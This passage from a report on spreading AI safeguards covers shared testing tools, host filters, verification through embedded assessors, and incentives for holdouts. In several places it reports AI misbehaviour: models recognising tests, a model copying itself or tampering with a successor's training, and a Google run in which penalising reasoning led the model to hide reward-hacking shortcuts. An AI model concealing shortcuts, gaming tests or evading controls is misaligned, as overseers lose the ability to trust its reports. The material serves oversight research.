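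Testing software has spread further, at least among organisations that specialise in testing models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a free toolkit with ready-made parts for writing prompts, giving a model tools and scoring its answers. METR has built its own testing platform on it and, in a statement the institute published, calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. Hundreds of users have contributed improvements to the toolkit. In June 2026 the institute also released an engineering playbook and parts of the other software it uses for testing.

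Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes the drawbacks of shared tools more frankly. Apollo replaced a framework it had built for its own needs with Inspect, which is less tailored to those needs and gives Apollo less control over the design. It warned that, in the worst case, disagreements over design could significantly slow its work. Apollo switched anyway, partly because it wanted to help build tools that everyone could use. This is good evidence that specialists find Inspect worth adopting, but weaker evidence that frontier developers would, since they can afford their own tools.

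Petri's use inside a frontier developer is better documented. Anthropic released the tool in October 2025 to automate part of the work of auditing models. It puts a model through long invented situations and looks for behaviour such as deception, flattery or help with harmful requests. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026). Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that the UK institute has used it too.

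In May 2026 Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on evaluation. Developers may be more willing to rely on a test that no rival controls, just as they may prefer a file format owned by a foundation. The new version of Petri came with an add-on that runs tests with a model's real instructions and surrounding software, which makes them harder for the model to recognise as tests.

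Like outside evaluators, Inspect and Petri can't make a developer act on a bad result. They help adoption mainly by making results comparable and checking easier, so that a small developer has fewer excuses for not checking.

### Checks at the host

Cloud platforms let customers use models from many developers without downloading them. The platform can inspect each prompt and answer and add a safeguard that the model's developer left out. Platforms differ in whether they do this by default. In 2025 Microsoft's Azure filtered the OpenAI models it hosted unless a customer got approval to turn the filter off, while customers of Amazon's Bedrock had to set up the equivalent filters themselves.

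Hosts have most influence over the largest models, because most people can't run them at home and will use them through a host. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, which takes at least ten of the chips that O'Brien and colleagues used for their retraining. A determined group can still rent that many chips and install the model themselves. The cloud company then supplies only the computers and usually can't see the prompts. Small models can run on a laptop, so people can use them without a host.

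Hosts have long used one safety default, called hash-matching, to find known images of child abuse. A program reduces each image to a short code, or hash, designed to stay nearly the same if someone resizes or slightly alters the picture. The host compares the hash with a list from a child-protection organisation and flags close matches, so it doesn't need its own copies of the known images. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed the best-known version, PhotoDNA, in 2009. American law requires online services to report abuse images they find but doesn't require them to search, so much of this protection depends on companies choosing to do so.

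The host has to decide how close a match must be. Suppose each code has 64 binary digits, the list has a million entries, and the codes of unrelated images are random. If the host accepts up to ten differing digits, it will wrongly flag about 1% of innocent images. If it accepts only up to five, it will wrongly flag fewer than one in two million but miss more altered copies. Longer codes make this choice easier.

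The same lists can clean training data. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used hash-matching to find suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. Removing them from the dataset protects every developer that later downloads it, but doesn't fix models already trained on the old version. Hash-matching can't recognise new images, including ones an AI has just generated, because their codes aren't on any list, so hosts need classifiers to find them.

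### When everyone shares the same flaw

A shared component can also spread danger. The security company HiddenLayer found that an attacker could take over the service that converted most models to safetensors. Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks* reports that this would have let the attacker hijack any model submitted for conversion and send malicious changes to any repository on Hugging Face. The flaw was in the service that made safetensors easy to adopt, not in the file format itself.

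A second safeguard helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first. If two classifiers each miss 5% of attacks and their errors are independent, together they miss only 0.25%. If they were trained on the same examples, they may miss nearly the same 5%, and the second adds little. A cloud platform that already uses a widely shared classifier would therefore gain more from adding one that another team built from different data than from adding a slightly better version of the first. The platform can also send an update to a few customers before everyone else.

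If every developer tests models on the same scenarios, a model that learns to recognise the style of those scenarios could pass at every company. Developers can share testing software and still write some of their own scenarios.

The owner of a shared service can partly make up for the risk by fixing a flaw once for everybody, whereas 200 separate systems would need 200 repairs. That isn't possible for weights people have already downloaded, since nobody can recall or update every copy. A developer should therefore test a safeguard more thoroughly before building it into an open-weight model than before adding it to a hosted one.

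### What each frontier developer still has to do

Frontier developers are the hardest to reach through defaults because they train their own base models, gather much of their own data and write much of their own software. A cleaner public dataset or a filter on another company's cloud changes little about a model that a developer uses only internally. O'Brien and colleagues noted that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had said precisely what they removed or how well it worked. Without those details, other developers can't adopt the same filters.

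Defaults suit techniques that work much the same way for every user and have little downside when left on. The more a technique depends on one model's internal workings or on a company's own decisions, the less a supplier can do.

| Technique | Where to build it in | What each frontier developer must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model files | Software libraries and model-sharing sites | Leave safe loading on |
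| Hash-matching | Public datasets and hosts | Check the data it collects itself |
| Filtering weapons knowledge | Base models | Filter every base model it trains |
| Classifiers that read text | Hosts and standard software | Set the strictness and test it against attacks |
| Probes of internal activity | No shared layer | Train and test one for each model |
| Training against hidden goals | Base models, if it survives retraining | Apply it and check the result |
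| Limits on AI agents inside the company | Partly in shared security software | Decide what the agents may do, and enforce it |

Filtering weapons knowledge falls between the two routes. One developer's decision can protect thousands of companies that build on its model, but every developer that trains a capable base model has to make the same decision. Someone trying to spread the technique could therefore skip most of those companies and concentrate on the few developers that supply their models. The best time to approach a developer is before it starts training a new base model. After that, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro, it can filter only the data it adds later.

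## How to check adoption and bring in the last developers

When frontier developers have to apply a safeguard themselves, somebody has to check whether they have. A company can truthfully say it uses a technique after adding it to a single product. Or it may apply the technique to everything it sells but not to the models that only its own staff use.

### What counts as adoption

Suppose a developer has a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Of this, 0.6 percentage points come from its best-known public model, 0.2 from a cheaper public model, and 1.2 from the agents its own engineers use. A technique cuts the risk from any model it covers by 90%.

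| Where the developer uses the technique | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Nowhere yet, though it has announced the technique | 2.00% |
| The best-known model | 1.46% |
| Both public models | 1.28% |
| Every model, including internal ones | 0.20% |

A customer of this developer would see the technique in every product and might assume that adoption was complete, but almost two thirds of the risk would remain. The numbers are invented. Internal models could matter less than this for misuse, since outsiders can't reach them, but they could easily matter more for loss of control. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. A misaligned model might set up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company or tamper with the training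 of its successor. Tests on the finished model also come too late for this kind of problem. Apollo points out that they could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

A record of adoption should have one row for each model a developer runs, including old versions still on sale and models still in training. Each row needs the date when the technique went live, its settings and the evidence for both. The settings matter because a developer can install a classifier but set its threshold so high that it blocks almost nothing. Each new model also needs a row, because a developer that used a technique in all its models in spring may have added one without it by autumn.

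### Public reports, ratings and audits

Public reports are the easiest evidence to get, and outsiders can check some of the claims in them. If a company says that a classifier guards its public model, anyone can try to get past the classifier. Outsiders can't test an internal model this way, so they have only the company's word.

Outside ratings make companies easier to compare, but they rest partly on what the companies say about themselves. For the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute (2025) sent companies a questionnaire. OpenAI replied that government institutes and independent laboratories had tested both early and near-final versions of its o3 model. This is useful information about o3, but it doesn't show which safeguards covered the models OpenAI was using internally. In the December 2025 edition, no company got more than a C+. The individual answers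 are more useful for checking adoption than the overall grade, which combines dozens of practices and could rise without a company adopting the technique in question.

Auditors can ask follow-up questions. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR used five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The audit also seems to have influenced Anthropic, since METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public report in the ways METR's review anticipated.

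METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the nearest thing so far to a survey across companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, so it could assess the risk from AI agents working inside each company. An exercise like this could easily include a standard question about each important safeguard. But this one covered a single month, and the four companies took part voluntarily. Any company could decline, and one that hadn't adopted the safeguards would be the most likely to.

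| Evidence | Does it cover internal models? | Who chooses what the outsider sees? |
|---|---|---|
| Public report | Only if the developer describes them | The developer |
| Outside rating | Mainly through the developer's own answers | The developer |
| One-off audit | Sometimes | Mostly the developer, though the auditor can ask for more |
| Resident assessor | Yes, within the agreed scope | Partly the assessor |

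The last column matters. Suppose a company runs 40 groups of internal agents, and four of them lack a safeguard. An assessor who inspects ten groups at random has a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four, and inspecting 20 raises this to 95%. If the company picks the groups, the assessor could inspect 36 and find none of the four.

### Assessors who work inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, partly to check whether the company followed its safety practices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work on these terms. Sam Altman had promised the same kind of access at OpenAI on 12 September, and on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo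 Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Internal resources that depend on the assessment, such as source code, training data and unfinished models |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Specific questions agreed in advance |
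| Length | Continuing, under Amodei's proposal | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can publish what it learns this way only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand | Assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
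| Comment on redactions | METR can say publicly whether it considers them justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Anthropic can redact information such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Six METR employees work at Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay METR for the work, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

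OpenAI's assessors have narrower jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, including during internal use. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, as described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarks that this looks a lot like contract work.

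Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of what Altman promised, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also calls it much more restrictive than that promise. The narrow scope is the main weakness for checking adoption, because METR could establish that a safeguard was in place throughout one training run and still know nothing about the next. Apollo's right to list the questions it couldn't answer is therefore valuable, since it lets readers see what nobody has checked.

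Anthropic's terms are better suited to the purpose, but they don't make METR a regulator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to people at the AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic published its terms a month after Gyges wrote, and their ban on vetoes addresses part of the complaint. The point about authority still stands, because METR can report that Anthropic has dropped a safeguard but can't make the company restore it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, adds in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and tests that others can repeat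 matter as well as access.

### How Google broke its own rule by accident

Even an honest developer can be wrong about what it has adopted. Many developers monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Google's practice is not to penalise anything in that reasoning, because penalising a model for mentioning a shortcut may train it to stop mentioning shortcuts.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by mistake. Google meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts (tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly), but the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

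| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's actual work | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of shortcuts really rose by 26%, the number of hidden ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 out of every 100 shortcuts to 46 out of every 126. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less often.

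The run was small and wasn't part of any model Google released, so the mistake probably did little harm. But before anyone noticed it, Google's staff could have sincerely written on a ratings questionnaire that the company never penalised reasoning. A manager who counted admitted shortcuts would even have thought the model was improving.

To catch this kind of mistake, an assessor needs to know what each automatic grader could read during training. The assessor can also look for shortcuts in a sample of finished work and check what share of them the model mentioned. If that share falls over time, it is a warning, whatever the company believes about its training. An assessor whose agreement covered only the largest training run would have missed Google's accident, which happened in a small one.

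### Why a developer holds out

Once the record shows which developers lack the technique, the next step is to find out why. Some can't make it work, and others would lose money by using it. The two are easy to confuse because it is less embarrassing for a company to claim technical difficulty than to admit it doesn't want to pay. Offering free engineering help is a cheap way to tell them apart, since a developer that couldn't manage alone will probably accept.

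Some holdouts don't believe that the technique works, or suspect that a rival's method will damage their model. Paying them does little to change their minds. Kano, the Nigerian state that had stopped polio vaccination, resumed it later in 2004 with vaccine from Indonesia, another country with a large Muslim population. Similarly, a Chinese developer may trust a test by a Chinese or Singaporean institute more than one by Anthropic, so the holdout should choose the tester and supply the model to be tested.

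The holdouts believe the technique works and could afford it, but they expect their rivals to cheat. Reports from assessors stationed at those rivals may reassure them.

### Who pays for the last adopter

The smallpox campaign struggled to find donors to help the weakest countries, even though the return was enormous. *COVID-19 Activities* (Sandler, 2023) explains why this happens so often. Suppose each of two countries gains 7 if both put in a unit of protection, and a unit costs 5. If both can pay, each ends up 2 ahead and neither can profit by free riding. But if one country has to buy both units, it spends 10 to gain 7 and loses 3, while the other gets 7 for nothing. Neither country will buy both, even though the two together would gain 4.

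If each country gains 12 instead of 7, the one that buys both units ends up 2 ahead. It would now rather pay than have nobody pay, but it would much rather have the other country pay, since it would then keep the full 12. Game theorists call this a game of chicken.

The five-developer game has the same problem when the fifth developer must spend 12 to gain 10, a loss of 2. The other four each gain 6 if the fifth joins them. Any of the four could cover the 2 and still be 4 ahead, but each would rather keep the whole 6 and let another developer pay.

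We can calculate how often this ends badly. Suppose the four decide separately, each pays with probability *p*, and anyone who decides to pay spends the full 2. Paying leaves a developer with 4 for certain. Waiting leaves it with 6 if at least one of the other three pays. The two choices are equally good when

6 × (1 − (1 − *p*)³) = 4,

so *p* is about 31%. The chance that nobody pays is then 0.69⁴, or 23%, even though every one of the four would gladly have paid if it had known that the others wouldn't. With only two potential payers the chance of failure is 11%, and with nine it is 29%. Sandler reaches a similar conclusion about countries, that having more of them able to help doesn't improve the prospects. A phone call between the four developers would probably solve a problem of this size.

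If the holdout is 10 short, no developer will pay alone, because it would lose 4. At least two have to pool their money.

| Who covers a shortfall of 10 | Each payer ends up with | Each other adopter ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | −4 | 6 |
| Two | 1 | 6 |
| Three | 2.7 | 6 |
| Four | 3.5 | – |

An even split among all four is unstable, though it looks fair. If one drops out, the other three still gain by paying, so the one that left gets 6 instead of 3.5. A second can drop out for the same reason. The last two will stay, since neither would pay the whole 10 alone. The four could prevent this with a contract under which nobody owes anything unless all of them sign, because each would then know that refusing meant getting nothing.

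A party with much more at stake than the others may pay for everyone. In another of Sandler's examples, four poor countries each need a unit of protection that costs 5. One rich country gains 28 if every country is protected, so it can buy five units for 25, including its own, and end up 3 ahead. A second rich country gains only 7 and lets the first one pay for the poor countries. For AI, the paying party would probably be a government, because the public loses far more in a disaster than any developer does.

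Payments also give developers a reason to hold out and exaggerate their costs. The four developers together gain 24 when the holdout joins, so a holdout that is 2 short could claim to be 20 short. Developers that have already adopted might claim to need support too. The payers should ask to see the holdout's accounts and cover only the costs it can document.

### Money or technology

The payers can also give the technique itself. Economists who study transfers between countries distinguish gifts of money from gifts in kind, and Sandler treats both as ways to strengthen a weakest link. The difference matters for the holdout that would spend 12 to gain 10. An unconditional gift of 2 in cash gives it no reason to adopt, because it can keep the cash either way and would still lose 2 by adopting. Cash works only if it is conditional on adoption, and somebody then has to check that the holdout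 has adopted the technique.

A working package that cuts the adoption cost from 12 to 9 makes adoption worthwhile for the holdout itself, so nobody has to enforce it if the other four have already adopted. If the package costs its donors less than 2, it is also cheaper than the cash payment. This is the strongest argument for transferring technology, and is closely related to Hoel and de Zeeuw's argument for research that makes adoption cheaper.

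The effect lasts only as long as the lower cost does. A safeguard with high running costs may need support every year, and a new generation of models may need a new package. A developer that expects free help may also put off work it could have done alone. Donors can limit such delays by announcing early which developers qualify and when the help will end.

### Promises between rivals

Promises can help with holdouts that distrust their rivals, even if nobody can enforce them. In a laboratory experiment in Vienna, each student in a group of ten had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. In one version, everybody lost €15 unless every member contributed at least 15 tokens. The students first decided without communicating. Then the researchers formed new groups, and each student announced a non-binding pledge that the whole group could see.

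| Contribution needed from every member | Groups that succeeded without pledges | Groups that succeeded with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 30% | 90% |
| Unknown, between 10 and 20 tokens | 2% | 15% |

(The second row gives average chances of success, because the required number was random.)

When the students knew the target, 99% of them contributed at least 15 tokens after pledging, which in groups of ten is just enough for about nine groups in ten to succeed. When they didn't know the target, 17% contributed fewer than 15. Average contributions hardly changed, but one low contribution could ruin a group's chances. Even when the requirement was somewhere between 14 and 16 tokens, the average chance of success with pledges was only 46%.

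AI developers are closer to the second row, because nobody knows how much safety is enough. They can still agree on a definite target, even though agreement won't remove that uncertainty. For example, they could promise that "every model we run, including internal ones, will have this safeguard by 1 March", which rivals can match and assessors can check. If they only promise to follow best practice, each company has to guess what the others mean by it.

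The students also kept their promises unusually well. In an earlier experiment, where the result depended on the total contributed rather than the lowest contribution, people gave only about half of what they had pledged. Those participants had played practice rounds and may have seen others break promises. Frontier developers have watched one another for years, and OpenAI's first agreements with assessors already offer less than Altman pledged. Developers will probably take a new promise more seriously if resident assessors at each company report on it at the same time.

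### How the Montreal Protocol used payments and trade

Some developers will refuse to adopt safety measures no matter what their rivals promise. The best precedent for dealing with them is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phased out the chemicals damaging the ozone layer. China and India stayed out at first. They used little of these chemicals per person but expected to need many more refrigerators, and the substitutes were expensive.

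The treaty's members dealt with this partly by restricting trade. From 1990 they stopped importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and they later extended the ban to exports and to products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. In London that year, they agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the documented extra expense of switching. Developing countries also got ten more years to comply. The fund's first budget was $160 million over three years, with another $80 million to follow if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every member of the United Nations did.

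The payments and the trade ban make each other more effective. Suppose a country loses 2 by joining, and loses 0.75 for each member that refuses to trade with it if it stays out. It takes three members to persuade it, because it then loses 2.25 by staying out, compared with 1.5 when there are only two. If the members also pay it 1, its loss from joining falls to 1 and two members are enough. Each new member then makes the threat stronger. Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the threat of trade restrictions worked so well that members hardly had to impose them.

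Even a treaty with universal membership needs checking. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, an atmospheric scientist, reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, had been rising since about 2012, although governments had reported almost no production. The next year another team traced 40–60% of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The scientists didn't need anyone's permission to discover this because the gas escapes into the air. A missing safeguard on an internal AI model leaves no such trace, so a similar agreement on AI would depend far more on people inside the companies.

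### Would either tool reach an AI holdout?

A Chinese developer may be willing to adopt safety measures, as Moonshot showed when it removed security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro. If one refused, American companies or the American government would find it politically very hard to pay a Chinese competitor to adopt them. Giving it a safety package is more realistic, as long as the package reveals little about how to make models more capable. The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so it has less trade pressure left to apply. Offering to relax those restrictions in return for verified adoption might be more persuasive, but it would also supply the computing power for a faster race. The EU can use access to its market as leverage only over a developer with many customers there.

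An American holdout is easier to influence. It can probably afford the technique, so a payment would mostly benefit its shareholders. Congress could instead require adoption by law. Without a law, federal agencies could refuse to buy from the holdout, and the EU could make adoption a condition of access to its market. Rival developers should not organise a boycott, because competition law is generally strict about such boycotts.

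Neither tool does much about an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so both have to work before release. A government or a group of developers could pay for the extra training that filtering a base model requires, in return for an independent check before the weights become public. Trade rules have the least effect on a developer that earns little from its model and wants as many people as possible to use it.

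Payments may bring in fewer holdouts in AI than they did under the ozone treaty, because they suit developers that really lack money or skill, and there may be few of those. Trade restrictions suit commercial developers with customers abroad. A well-funded developer could resist both if it had its government's support and either served its home market or gave its models away.

### Insurance as a private lever

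Insurers could put pressure on developers without a treaty, but ordinary insurance gives a new reason to adopt only to companies that underestimate their risks. In the worked sheet, classifiers cut the yearly chance of a $1.5 billion loss from 2% to 0.4%. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, this lowers a fair premium from $30 million to $6 million. A careful company has already counted that $24 million as a reduction in its expected losses, so the discount doesn't change its decision. The premium may still persuade a company that underestimates those losses, because it turns a vague danger into a yearly bill.

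Insurance gives developers a much stronger reason to adopt the classifiers if it covers harm to the public. If the law made every developer insure against $10 billion of such harm, the classifiers would save a developer another $160 million a year in premiums. The 2026 design costs $44.6 million even if no rival adopts it, so nearly any developer would install it. Large customers could create a similar incentive without a law by buying only from insured suppliers.

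A stronger version could follow American nuclear power, where each reactor's operator buys insurance for the first $500 million of damage and all the operators share the costs above that, up to about $16 billion in total. Suppose five AI developers shared a $10 billion loss equally, whoever caused it. A holdout with a 2% yearly risk of causing such a loss would cost each of the other four an average of $40 million a year. If it installed the classifiers, this would fall to $8 million, saving the four a total of $128 million a year. That gives them a good reason to help the holdout or to press the government to act, though they would still have to agree on who pays.

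The main difficulty is setting the premium, because insurers usually rely on past claims and there are none from an AI catastrophe. A flaw in a shared safeguard could also lead to claims from every developer in the same year, which insurers try hard to avoid. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurers might cover smaller accidents first and leave the largest losses to governments.

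An insured developer also loses less if there is a disaster, so it may take more risk unless its premium rises when it drops a safeguard. The insurer therefore has to know which models the safeguard covers and whether it works, including on models the public never sees. It could pay assessors to check this and refuse to insure a company that won't let them in. A holdout could still go uninsured if neither the law nor its customers required insurance.
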